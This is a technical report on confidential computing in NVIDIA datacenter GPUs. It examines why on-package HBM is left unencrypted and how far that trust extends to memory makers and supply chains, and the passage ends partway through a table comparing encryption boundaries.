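# Trusting On-Package HBM in Datacenter GPU Confidential Computing

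## HBM, GPU packages and confidential computing

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that let a customer run programs on someone else's computer while hiding the data from the computer's owner. Cloud companies sell it to hospitals, banks and AI developers. For years only CPUs had it. NVIDIA, the main designer of datacenter GPUs (the processors that train and run most large AI models), brought it to GPUs with the H100, part of its Hopper generation, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell. In confidential mode, these GPUs encrypt the data they exchange with the CPU but not the contents of their own main memory. That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which other companies make and which sits in the same package as the processor.

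The case for and against leaving HBM in plaintext turns on the anatomy of the package and on what confidential computing actually guarantees.

### Inside the package

A datacenter GPU is a package containing many separate pieces of silicon, called dies. The compute die, which NVIDIA designs, holds the processor cores, caches, memory controllers and encryption engines. In Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, NVIDIA joins two compute dies in one package, and each die is about as big as chipmaking equipment can print.

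The HBM sits beside the compute die in stacks. Each stack consists of DRAM dies (DRAM is the ordinary main memory of computers) on top of a base die, which contains the stack's interface and test logic. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives the usual height as eight or twelve DRAM dies plus the base die. Vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias, about 40 micrometres apart, carry power and signals through the dies. The whole stack is less than a millimetre tall. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* covers a teardown of a stack that Micron made for a Blackwell GPU, with twelve DRAM dies of 24 gigabits each, or 36 GB in all. Eight such stacks give the 288 GB that NVIDIA lists for that GPU.

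The compute die and the HBM stacks sit on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, often made of silicon, that connects them. HBM needs the interposer because it uses so many wires. Patel and colleagues count more than a thousand between the compute die and a single stack of HBM3E, the type in Blackwell. Wiring that dense does not fit on an ordinary circuit board or on the package substrate, the coarser board under the interposer that spreads the connections out to the solder balls on the package's underside.

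The stacks also have to sit right against the compute die, since longer wires would add delay and use more energy. In the usual layout, two edges of the die face memory and the other two carry traffic out of the package, including the links that NVIDIA encrypts.

### How a read travels

When a core on an H100 needs one of a model's weights (the learned values in a neural network), the hardware first checks the caches on the compute die. NVIDIA lists the largest as 50 MB, tiny compared with the HBM. With a large model, the weight will usually not be in the caches, so the request goes to a memory controller.

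The controller translates the address into a stack, a DRAM die, and a row and column of cells. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*, the full chip design has twelve 512-bit controllers for six stacks, or two per stack. Driver circuits at the edge of the GPU die then send the command across the interposer to the base die, which passes it up the vias.

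Each DRAM cell stores one bit as a small electric charge. The command opens a whole row of cells at once. Their charges flow onto shared wires, where amplifiers sense them as ones and zeros, and the column address selects the bits the core requested. Those bits go down the vias, through the base die and across the interposer to the controller, then through the cache to the core. Writes follow the same path in reverse, so every bit that enters or leaves a stack passes through its base die and over the interposer.

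Data on this route is already in plaintext. NVIDIA explains that in confidential mode, the H100's compute engines run plaintext code on plaintext data in GPU memory. The compute die decrypts incoming data before sending it to HBM.

In conventional HBM, the memory company supplies the DRAM dies and the base die, while the accelerator's designer keeps the controller on its own compute die, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*. In August 2026 NVIDIA announced NVHBM, a design that moves the controller into the base die and narrows the connection across the interposer. NVIDIA plans to use the design in future GPUs but has not named the first one.

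### Memory on the board, memory in sockets

Most computers keep their memory outside the processor's package. Gaming graphics cards use GDDR, which is memory chips soldered to the circuit board around the GPU. Each chip has only 32 data wires running across the board, so the wires have to switch very fast. Server CPUs use DDR, which is memory chips on modules that a technician can pull out of a socket by hand. Supermicro, for example, sells a server with eight Blackwell GPUs and 32 of these modules.

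Moving memory into the package increases bandwidth, the amount of data that can move per second. Bandwidth in bytes per second is the number of data wires times the bits per second on each wire, divided by eight. At launch the H100 had five working HBM stacks (a sixth was a dummy), each with 1,024 data wires running at 4.8 gigabits per second per wire, for a total of about 3 terabytes per second. The newer HBM4 standard doubles the wires to 2,048 per stack.

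The current figures below come from NVIDIA's H100 product page, its *Components* specification for Blackwell servers, and its page for Rubin systems. The last column is capacity divided by bandwidth.

| GPU | Generation | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM) | Hopper | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms |
| B200 | Blackwell | 180 GB | up to 8 TB/s | 23 ms |
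| B300 | Blackwell | 288 GB | up to 8 TB/s | 36 ms |
| Rubin | Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms |

Older articles give Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s, but NVIDIA lowered that figure in September 2026 without an announcement, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The B300's 288 GB is its physical capacity. NVIDIA elsewhere lists 2.1 TB for a board of eight, a little over 260 GB each, so software can probably use somewhat less.

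For comparison, the same Blackwell server specification calls for at least 500 gigabytes per second from all of the CPU's DDR memory together. At that rate, reading 288 GB would take more than half a second. The gap matters for language models because, as Patel and colleagues describe, the weights stay in HBM while the model is in service, next to a running record of each conversation called the KV cache, and the GPU rereads both for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. Memory speed usually limits the output more than arithmetic does. HBM therefore holds the model and what its users have typed into it together, and these are the things a customer would most want to hide.

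### What confidential computing guarantees

Encryption has long been a good way to protect data at rest on a disk and data in transit over a network. Data in use is harder to protect, because a processor normally needs the plaintext to compute with it.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group under the Linux Foundation, defines confidential computing as protecting data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment. The consortium's definition, as NVIDIA quotes it, says this environment gives some level of assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the data, and integrity means that they cannot alter data or code without detection. Integrity can matter as much as confidentiality, since someone who could change a model's weights or instructions unnoticed could change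 its answers.

The outsiders here include the people who run the machine. A cloud server runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into many virtual machines (VMs) for different customers, or tenants. The hypervisor can ordinarily read every VM's memory, so each tenant depends on the cloud company to be honest and keep intruders out. A confidential VM removes that dependence. AMD and Intel build CPUs that block the hypervisor's access to a confidential VM's memory and encrypt the VM's data in the DDR modules. When a confidential VM uses a GPU, NVIDIA's driver inside the VM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key and encrypt the data that passes between them. Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs, but Hopper does not. Hardware firewalls keep the host out of protected GPU memory, and the GPU's firmware wipes that memory at a reset before another tenant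 can use it.

NVIDIA's white papers differ on how far the guarantee extends to people with physical access to the hardware. The 2022 white paper on the H100's architecture said that even "anyone with physical access" would be unable to view or modify users' code and data. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) makes a narrower claim. It says the design protects against basic physical attacks, but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service. Excluding denial of service is reasonable, since a datacenter's owner can always cut the power.

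For the basic attacks, Nertney and Mandakolathur set the goal that "interposers" on connections such as PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and a GPU, or DDR memory should leak nothing. They mean bus interposers, which are probe boards that an attacker inserts in a connector to record the traffic. The interposer inside a GPU package is a different component and a normal part of the product.

### Trusted and trustworthy

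Security engineers call a component trusted if it could break the security guarantee by misbehaving. The term does not imply that the component is trustworthy, meaning that there is good reason to think it behaves as it should. For example, a bank's night guard with a key to the vault is trusted in this sense from his first shift, whatever the bank knows about him.

A system's trusted computing base is all of its trusted hardware and software. Designers try to keep it small because every part has to be correct. The main achievement of confidential computing is to remove the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud company's staff from it. The base still includes the CPU and its microcode, the GPU's compute die and firmware, NVIDIA's driver, and the operating system and programs that the customer runs inside the confidential VM. It also includes the HBM stacks and the interposer,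 because they store and carry plaintext.

Attestation lets a customer check the machine before sending it anything secret. Each H100 has a unique private key, permanently set in on-chip fuses at the factory. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key, so a valid certificate identifies the device as a genuine NVIDIA GPU. While booting, the GPU computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of its firmware and important settings. It signs these measurements and sends them out as a report. A verifier, either software in the customer's VM or a service that NVIDIA hosts, checks the certificate, confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked it, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA supplies. Programs may use the GPU only after the check succeeds.

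Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a trustworthy system as one whose parts users can verify through mechanisms that establish their authenticity. This is a reasonable engineering definition, but a genuine part can still be defective or malicious. They write that a host that has merely booted has "implicitly trusted the hardware vendors" to have done the right thing. Attestation fills this gap with evidence that a device is genuine and has the right firmware and configuration. That is strong evidence against a counterfeit GPU or an outdated, vulnerable firmware version, but it has much less bearing on what a factory put into the die next to the one that signs the report.

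### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip or package during design, fabrication or assembly. It typically has a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the trojan, such as a particular value on a data bus or a certain number of clock cycles since power-on. The payload is what the trojan then does, such as copying a secret key to an output pin, corrupting a calculation or disabling the chip. The chip works normally until the trigger occurs, and because no factory can test every possible input, a well-chosen trigger may never occur during testing. Some trojans have no trigger and leak information continuously. A trojan differs from a design bug because it is deliberate, and from a bus interposer because it is already in the product when the customer receives it.

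A trojan in the compute die would be serious, but NVIDIA designed that die and can compare the manufactured chip with its own design. Memory companies both design and build the HBM, and a contract manufacturer makes the interposer. A customer's weights, prompts and code are in plaintext in these parts while the GPU runs in confidential mode. The question is whether the customer has good reason to rely on them.

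## Where Hopper and Blackwell encrypt data and where they do not

When a customer starts a confidential language-model service on an H100, software in the confidential VM copies the model weights from the CPU's memory to the GPU's HBM over a PCIe link, inside a server that someone else controls. Engineers routinely record PCIe traffic with analysers to debug new chips, and an attacker can do the same. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in GPU memory, cites an earlier attack, Hermes, in which researchers rebuilt neural networks without loss from recorded PCIe traffic alone.

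Tracing one 64 MB block of a large model's weights makes it fairly easy to see what NVIDIA encrypts and where the encryption ends.

### From the confidential VM to a GPU core

The block starts in the confidential VM's private memory, which the CPU encrypts with a key unique to that VM. By default, the CPU blocks outside devices, including the GPU, from accessing this memory. The VM therefore has to encrypt the block with a key that the GPU also holds before sending it.

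NVIDIA's driver sets up that key when it first connects to the GPU. It opens a session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard by which a device proves its identity and exchanges keys. In that session, the driver and the GPU's firmware run a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which gives both the same secret without sending it. In the textbook version, one side picks a private number *a* and sends *g^a*, the other picks *b* and sends *g^b*, and each computes *g^(ab)* (all modulo a large prime). An eavesdropper who sees both messages cannot feasibly compute the result. Without the GPU's signature, which traces back to the private key in its fuses, a hostile hypervisor could still sit in the middle and run a separate exchange with each side.

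Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University traced this process on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver to see what passed between it and the GPU. They located the GPU's end of the session in the GPU System Processor, a small processor on the compute die that runs the management firmware. The two sides derive 44 keys from the one shared secret. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, the hardware units that move data in and out of GPU memory. (NVIDIA also calls them DMA engines, for direct memory access.) Each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has one key per direction for user programs and another per direction for kernel software. The block of weights will use a key for CPU-to-GPU transfers by a user program.

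The VM encrypts the block with AES-GCM under a 256-bit key. AES is the standard cipher for bulk data, and GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) is a way of using it that both hides data and detects changes to it. GCM needs a 96-bit number called an initialization vector, or IV, which has to differ for every message under the same key. The cipher encrypts a series of counter values that begins from the IV, and the output is a stream of random-looking bits, S(K, IV). Combining this stream with the plaintext P by exclusive-or gives the ciphertext C:

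C = P ⊕ S(K, IV)

The receiver generates the same stream and XORs it with the ciphertext to recover P. If two messages ever used the same key and IV, XORing their ciphertexts would cancel the stream, leaving C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. An eavesdropper could then learn which bits of the plaintexts differ without having the key. GCM also produces an authentication tag, a short checksum that nobody can compute without the key. If someone alters the ciphertext in transit, the tag does not match and the transfer fails.

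The IV also stops replays, in which an attacker records a valid message and resends it later. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the receiver ignores any IV sent with a message and uses its own count, which goes up by one after each decryption. The receiver therefore uses the wrong IV for a replayed message, and the tag check fails.

The IV counter can run out. NVIDIA's (2025) release notes for the r580 driver list IV exhaustion as a known issue that crashes applications in Protected PCIe mode, Hopper's mode for eight GPUs. A 96-bit counter would last more than two trillion years at a billion messages a second, so presumably part of the IV identifies the channel and only the rest counts messages. A new key solves the problem, but the r580 driver could not replace keys during a session in Protected PCIe mode, and NVIDIA advised shutting down the confidential VM and restarting it. The r580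 driver also lacked key replacement on Blackwell.

The driver then places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, a staging area from which the GPU can fetch it. The buffer is made of pages that the VM has marked as shared, which lifts the CPU's protection from them. The host can also read the buffer, but sees only ciphertext.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), who both work at the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai, measured this step on a server with eight B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They put a probe on OpenSSL, the library that handles cryptography on the CPU side, and sent 8.25 GiB from a GPU to the VM. They recorded 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. If loading works in the same units, the 64 MB block crosses in about 125 pieces, each with its own IV and tag. Only about one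 CPU core encrypts at a time for each GPU, and more threads do not help. The transfer peaks near 10 GB/s, so the block takes roughly 7 milliseconds.

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found a similar limit on a B300. Their company, Tinfoil, runs AI models in confidential VMs. Transfers using "pinned" memory, which programmers normally choose because the GPU can read it directly, slowed from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s. They give the Linux kernel's bounce buffer as an example of the staging area. Asad and Grunseid traced that buffer and saw only disk and network traffic pass through it, so the NVIDIA driver evidently manages its own buffers.

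At the far end of the link, a copy engine fetches each piece, checks its tag, decrypts it in hardware, and writes the plaintext to HBM. Gu and colleagues had to infer this last step for weights because CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on the GPU, is closed source. They could see that CUDA requests the copy engines' keys from the driver, but not how it uses them. Their inference agrees with NVIDIA's description of DMA engines that decrypt incoming data.

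The GPU stores the plaintext in the compute protected region, the part of its memory that confidential mode blocks the host and other GPUs from accessing. A core then reads the weights from HBM without a key, because the key that protected them on PCIe is not used to store them in HBM.

The weights are exposed for much longer in HBM than on the PCIe link. Filling a B200's 180 GB at 10 GB/s takes about 18 seconds, but the plaintext copy stays in HBM, unchanged, for as long as the model is in service, which can be weeks.

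Blackwell GPUs also support a newer approach that removes the bounce buffer. It uses two PCIe standards, TDISP and IDE, which let a confidential VM give a device access to its private memory and have hardware encrypt the link. The CPU and any PCIe switch in between must support them too. In June 2026, Verma and Drean were still waiting for Linux and other software to add support. Removing the bounce buffer would make loading faster, but the data would still be stored as plaintext in HBM.

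### What the encrypted links cost

Verma and Drean sum up their measurements as "GPU math is free". Confidential mode slows a program when data or a command crosses an encrypted link, but hardly slows it while the GPU works on data it already has.

When a model generates text, protecting commands adds more overhead than protecting bulk data. To start a kernel (a function that runs on the GPU), the CPU sends a command through a protected channel. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on. In their synthetic program, which imitates one step of a language model with about 181 launches, each step took 2.41 times as long with confidential mode on. When they recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a sequence that the GPU can replay from a single command, it took 1.04 times as long.

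That explains why published overheads vary so much. Asad and Grunseid report throughput losses of about 1–3% for well-configured serving on B200s and 30–40% for out-of-the-box software. Verma and Drean report increases in the delay between tokens ranging from about 1% with software that NVIDIA has tuned for confidential mode to over 100% when an untuned server has few users. HBM encryption isn't needed to explain any of these figures, but they don't rule it out.

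### Firewalls around the protected region

If a GPU is not in confidential mode, the host's administrator can read its memory without special equipment. The CPU can address the GPU's control registers and memory as if they were its own, through several windows called base address registers (BARs). Confidential mode has to close these windows because the data they expose is not encrypted.

Hardware filters on the compute die control access to the protected region of memory. A PCIe firewall blocks the host from this region and from most control registers, and an NVLink firewall blocks other GPUs. Once one of the GPU's own compute engines has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks it from accessing memory outside, and any attempt causes a fault. The copy engines can move data out, but their hardware encrypts it.

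NVIDIA adapted this design from its GPUs' video protected region, which held decoded Hollywood movies in memory and let only the display hardware send them out. Both designs leave the data unencrypted in memory and protect it by controlling which parts of the chip can move it and where they can send it.

Gu and colleagues tested the register firewall by acting as a hostile host. Their program read the H100's entire 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, for about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 reads, or 0.02%, returned a non-zero value.

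This is good evidence that the filter works, though the evidence has some gaps. A zero can mean that the firewall hides a register or that no register exists at that address. NVIDIA has not published what the 1,042 exposed fields contain, and Gu and colleagues ask it to do so. The scan also tested only register reads and did not try to read the protected memory itself.

An attacker might also try to reach tenant data through a server's management and debugging features. Large datacenters manage servers through a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that can reach nearly everything in the machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block this controller from reaching tenant data and let it read only basic health information. Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a common hardware debugging port, and the performance counters,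 which an observer might use to guess what a program is doing.

All of these measures control requests that arrive at the compute die or start there. Encryption instead changes the data itself, so stolen data is useless. Jain and colleagues note that access control determines who may read the weights in HBM but leaves the bits in the DRAM cells in plaintext. Someone who could read those cells directly, or tap the wires on the interposer, would bypass the firewall, and the base die already has that kind of access.

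### What the host can still see

Encryption on PCIe covers message contents but leaves some metadata readable. Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU and found weaknesses in several.

The driver manages the GPU by sending commands to the GPU System Processor through queues in shared memory. The commands' contents are encrypted, but most of their metadata is not, so a host can follow the progress of the driver's calls. The host can also alter the pointers that mark the current place in each queue, which might let it reorder, repeat or drop commands. Small memory transfers through the same processor all take about the same time, but 4,096-byte transfers take noticeably longer, so an observer could learn something about a transfer's size by timing it.

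Memory scrubbing, which erases data before the GPU reuses the space, has a similar weakness. The driver signs the scrubbing commands but does not encrypt them, so the host can see when scrubbing happens. The signal that reports completion is unprotected, so a host could tamper with it.

None of these problems exposes a customer's weights or prompts to the host. Gu and colleagues don't conclude whether CUDA's own traffic, which carries that data, is secure, because the software is closed source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. They tested only one H100 with two older drivers, so later releases may have fixed some of these problems.

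### Product by product

Whether NVIDIA encrypts a connection depends on the GPU's generation, the mode, and where the memory is located. The table shows what each product encrypts. "Not used" means that the VM has only one GPU, so it has no GPU-to-GPU traffic to protect.

| Product and mode | PCIe (CPU to GPU) | NVLink (GPU to GPU) | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | Encrypted | Not used | HBM, plaintext |
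| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted | Plaintext | HBM, plaintext |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Encrypted | Encrypted | HBM, plaintext |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Encrypted | Not used | GDDR7, encrypted |
| Rubin | Not covered by the 2025 documents | Not covered | Not covered |

Protected PCIe mode, in the second row, gives a single confidential VM all eight GPUs in an air-cooled Hopper server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. It protects traffic over PCIe but leaves traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, in plaintext. The mode relies on no other customer sharing the GPUs or switches, so no other customer's software can intercept that traffic.

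Protected PCIe mode is a reasonable defence against software but weaker against physical access, because it leaves NVLink unencrypted, and NVLink runs outside the package across the server's circuit boards. The traffic is sensitive because when a model is too big for one GPU, the GPUs exchange partial results derived from users' prompts many times for every token. NVIDIA therefore does not encrypt everything that leaves the package in this mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPUs encrypt "all ingress and egress paths", but their description of Protected PCIe mode lists NVLink as unencrypted.

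Jain and colleagues also mistakenly describe NVLink as encrypted in confidential mode on both Hopper and Blackwell. A user on NVIDIA's developer forum made the same mistake about Hopper in a thread titled *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, asking why its NVLink encryption was so slow. The reply was that Protected PCIe mode does not encrypt NVLink, and that Blackwell has dedicated cryptographic hardware that runs at or near the full speed of the link.

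Confidential mode slows NVLink on Hopper, which can be mistaken for a sign that the link is encrypted. Verma and Drean measured an extra 9–13 microseconds for each small exchange on Hopper and 10–15 on Blackwell. For large transfers, Hopper kept 94% of its normal bandwidth and Blackwell 89%. Verma and Drean attribute most of the delay to setup work in NVIDIA's firmware, which happens with or without encryption, so a slowdown in confidential mode is poor evidence that a link is encrypted.

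Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper described a multi-GPU mode for Blackwell, with up to eight GPUs in one VM and encrypted NVLink between them. According to the r580 release notes from the same month, the driver supported only one B200 per confidential VM, a limit NVIDIA called temporary. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running eight B200s in one VM with NVLink encryption on, and Verma and Drean were doing the same with eight B300s, both on driver 595.71.05. Asad and Grunseid reported 10–13% overhead for training on eight GPUs, nearly all of it from encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

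The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a datacenter card for both AI and graphics, has 96 GB of GDDR7, according to NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge*. Unlike HBM, this memory is outside the package, where a probe could reach its wires. In the r580 release notes, NVIDIA states that transactions between this GPU and its "external video memory DRAM" are encrypted. NVIDIA does not name the algorithm in that statement or claim that the GPU would detect data in memory being altered or replaced with an old copy.

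NVIDIA encrypts the main memory of a Blackwell GPU it sells, the RTX PRO 6000. That memory has much lower bandwidth than HBM, so the card does not prove that encrypting HBM would add little overhead.

The white paper and the r580 notes cover only Hopper and Blackwell products, so they can't be used to fill in the row for Rubin. Assuming that Rubin's HBM4 follows the Blackwell pattern would be a mistake, because NVIDIA makes this choice again with each generation.

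### The DRAM Encryption Mode setting

Recent versions of nvidia-smi, the command-line tool administrators use to check on NVIDIA GPUs, have a "DRAM Encryption Mode" field that appears to show whether any given GPU encrypts its DRAM. According to the manual, the field can be "Enabled" or "Disabled", and a change takes effect only after a reboot. The tool prints "N/A" for data that a device does not support.

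The programming library beneath the tool has a matching function. NVIDIA's *Device Queries* restricts it to "Blackwell or newer" GPUs that support DRAM encryption. This excludes Hopper, as well as any Blackwell GPU without that support.

NVIDIA doesn't name any boards in either place. The setting presumably applies to the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, because the r580 notes describe encrypted memory on that card. Other Blackwell cards with GDDR7 may support it as well. The wording would also cover a Rubin GPU with DRAM encryption, but it isn't evidence that NVIDIA has built one.

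The manual says the field depends on the error-correction part of the GPU's configuration storage, while the library's documentation names a separate entry, apparently for DRAM encryption. The manual's wording may be a copying mistake, since it closely follows the description of the error-correction setting just below. Neither description mentions confidential mode, so it is unclear whether turning that mode on also turns on memory encryption or whether an administrator has to do it separately.

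### The dispute over Blackwell's HBM

Not everyone agrees that the B200 and B300 keep plaintext in HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study of confidential computing overheads on CPUs and GPUs, states that the B100, another Blackwell GPU, adds encryption for both HBM and NVLink. If this were right, a malicious part in an HBM stack could read only ciphertext on current hardware, and most of the concern about trusting those parts would apply only to Hopper.

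They are right about NVLink but give no source for HBM, and they had no B100 to test. They ran their GPU experiments on an H100 rented from Microsoft Azure, and they note that no cloud provider then offered the B100 in a confidential configuration. They also expected Blackwell to be slower than the H100 in confidential mode, because memory encryption had added a lot of overhead in their CPU tests.

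Later measurements do not support that. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode had almost no effect on computation inside a B200 and reduced usable memory by only a fixed amount of about 700 MB. These results are consistent with plaintext HBM, but they are weak evidence for it because Blackwell's NVLink hardware encrypts at close to full speed, and a similar engine on the memory path might be just as hard to detect from the outside.

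Unlike Chrapek and colleagues, Jain and colleagues write that Hopper and Blackwell control access to HBM but do not encrypt its contents. They also offer no test of this claim, and it appears right beside their mistake about Hopper's NVLink, so it is weak evidence on its own.

Verma and Drean, who had run confidential workloads on both generations, also say that HBM is unencrypted. They did not probe an HBM stack either, but their company sells confidential AI services and would have good reason to mention HBM encryption if it existed. NVIDIA draws the protection boundary around the whole package, including the HBM. Verma and Drean mistakenly place it at the die, saying that confidential computing treats everything outside the die as exposed and so all data leaving it must be encrypted. That rule would require encrypting HBM too, since it is outside the compute die.

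Loose wording has probably added to the confusion about whether HBM is encrypted. In their introduction, Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of encrypted boundaries covers only PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that HBM is encrypted. But their white paper also covers the H100, and NVIDIA has said that the H100 does not encrypt its HBM, on the grounds that common physical attack tools cannot reach it. The keys most likely protect data moving between the two memories.

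The best evidence that the B200 does not encrypt its HBM is in the r580 release notes. NVIDIA describes the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 in consecutive, nearly identical entries. Both list one GPU per VM, a bounce buffer, encrypted transfers, and no key replacement, but only the RTX PRO 6000 entry adds that traffic to the GPU's main memory is encrypted. If both GPUs had memory encryption, it is hard to see why NVIDIA would advertise it for the graphics card and leave it out for its flagship AI GPU.

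The B200 and B300 almost certainly hold plaintext in HBM in confidential mode, at least with drivers up to mid-2026. Some doubt remains because the evidence for Blackwell comes from NVIDIA's omissions and outside users' reports, not from a direct statement like the one for the H100. Anyone with a B200 in confidential mode could check by querying nvidia-smi for its DRAM Encryption Mode. "N/A" or "Disabled" would support this conclusion, and "Enabled" would overturn it.

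## Why NVIDIA leaves on-package HBM unencrypted

NVIDIA gave its reason for leaving HBM in plaintext in one sentence of its 2023 introduction to confidential computing on the H100: on-package memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted". NVIDIA's engineers repeated the point in a longer account that year and gave bus interposers as an example of such tools.

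Both times, the sentence appears in a list of things that run as fast in confidential mode as without it. Memory bandwidth is on the list because the GPU does no cryptography when it accesses HBM. The sentence therefore contains both a security claim and a performance benefit, and NVIDIA does not say which was its reason for leaving HBM unencrypted.

The 2023 introduction also lists "physical attacks", without qualification, among the threats that the H100 protects against. The narrower promise that Nertney and Mandakolathur made two years later fits plaintext HBM much better, because cutting open a package to tap its memory is among the most sophisticated physical attacks.

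### The argument in three premises

NVIDIA does not spell out its reasoning, but its one sentence justifies the design only if three things are true:

1. Attackers get access to the GPU only after the factories have finished it.
2. Ordinary tools cannot reach the wiring inside the package.
3. Encrypting data at the speed of HBM would cost more than the extra protection is worth.

The premise about slowdown depends on the other two. If no attacker can reach the HBM, encrypting it adds no protection and even a 1% slowdown is a waste, but if some attacker can reach it, a 1% slowdown might be well worth accepting.

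NVIDIA's argument has no premise about who made the memory. An "attack tool" is something a person brings to a finished server. An engineer who can alter the design of a base die before production needs no such tool, because the die is already connected to every data wire in the stack. The argument therefore does not cover that engineer, even if NVIDIA is right about attack tools.

### Attackers who come after the factory

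NVIDIA assumes a strong attacker, but one who targets a finished, working GPU in a datacenter. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model allows the host's operator to monitor and alter traffic between the CPU and the GPU, replace the GPU's firmware, reassign the GPU from one confidential VM to another, or pull it out of its slot.

Nertney and Mandakolathur come closest to discussing the supply chain when they write that hardware vendors give customers ways to be confident that nobody "meaningfully modified" the hardware undetected during shipping, which is often global. That covers tampering between the vendor and the datacenter, but not a change that a supplier made before the product was finished. Neither their list of in-scope threats nor their list of out-of-scope threats has an entry for manufacture.

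The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) contains the closest thing the industry has to a common threat model. The Consortium sets the modest goal that attacking the protected environment should not be "economically or logically viable" for whoever owns or runs the machine. It acknowledges that this phrase makes assumptions about the attacker, and that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently.

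The Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model covers cheap physical attacks, such as monitoring a bus, plugging a malicious device into a port, or removing DRAM that has been chilled so it briefly keeps its contents. It excludes attacks that need long or invasive access, such as scraping down a chip or probing it with an electron microscope.

The Consortium's scope excludes supply-chain attacks on the components that provide the protection, such as attacks during chip manufacture or when the manufacturer generates or installs a chip's keys. It includes "gross" changes, such as an added debugging port.

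NVIDIA's silence about manufacture is therefore consistent with the industry's own rules. The rule is also reasonable, because a CPU cannot protect a customer from a trojan among the circuits that provide the protection. Every system of this kind has to trust some piece of silicon, and excluding attacks on that piece honestly acknowledges this limit.

An HBM stack is a different case. The Consortium's exclusion applies to parts that provide the protection directly, such as the CPU, but not to other parts of the host, such as a DDR module. The CPU encrypts what it sends to the module, so the customer doesn't need to trust the module's maker to keep the data secret.

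Like a DDR module, HBM does not encrypt data, sign reports or control access. But it receives plaintext, so a customer has to trust it as though it were part of the processor. If the exclusion covers HBM, it does so only because NVIDIA decided not to encrypt the data there, so the exclusion can't be a reason for that decision.

It is also unclear what counts as a gross change inside a package, because the Consortium gives one example and no general test. An extra die slipped into a stack might count, since a teardown would reveal it. A few thousand altered transistors in a base die presumably would not, and a memory company's own staff could make that sort of change.

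The Consortium's more recent *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), whose lead editor is a principal engineer from NVIDIA, acknowledges that confidential computing does not protect against all physical attacks and depends partly on the datacenter's physical security. It adds nothing about manufacture and refers readers to the older analysis for more detail, so the 2022 scope appears to stand. Physical security is a sensible second defense against a technician with a probe, but it does not protect against a part that was altered before delivery.

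The Consortium says customers can base their trust in excluded parts on independent laboratory evaluations, vendors' security statements, audits of open components, or certification by standards bodies. For HBM, any of these would also have to cover the companies that make the memory.

### The edge of the package and the edge of the die

The argument for trusting on-package memory predates NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) proposed *Graviton*, one of the first designs for protected computing on a GPU. They noted that ordinary memory connects to the processor through copper traces on a circuit board, which are easy to snoop on and tamper with. Server GPUs, however, had recently moved to stacked memory on silicon interposers. Volos and colleagues judged it extremely hard to open such a package and tap the interposer, even for someone holding the GPU, so they considered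 it reasonable to trust the memory inside.

Gu and colleagues defended the same exclusion in 2026, arguing that dense wiring and protective layers make a modern package difficult to probe and that the attempt would quite likely destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues disagree, writing that hardware probing could recover plaintext weights from HBM even with confidential mode on. None of the three papers includes a probing attempt, so the disagreement is between two expert judgements and one. NVIDIA's own claim is easier to defend than any of these because it concerns only everyday tools.

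What follows from the claim is a boundary drawn around the package, not around the die, where Verma and Drean put it. The two boundaries give different answers in one place:

| Where the data is | Rule: encrypt whatever leaves the die | Rule: encrypt whatever leaves the package |
|---|---|---|
| Caches and cores on the compute die | Plaintext | Plaintext |
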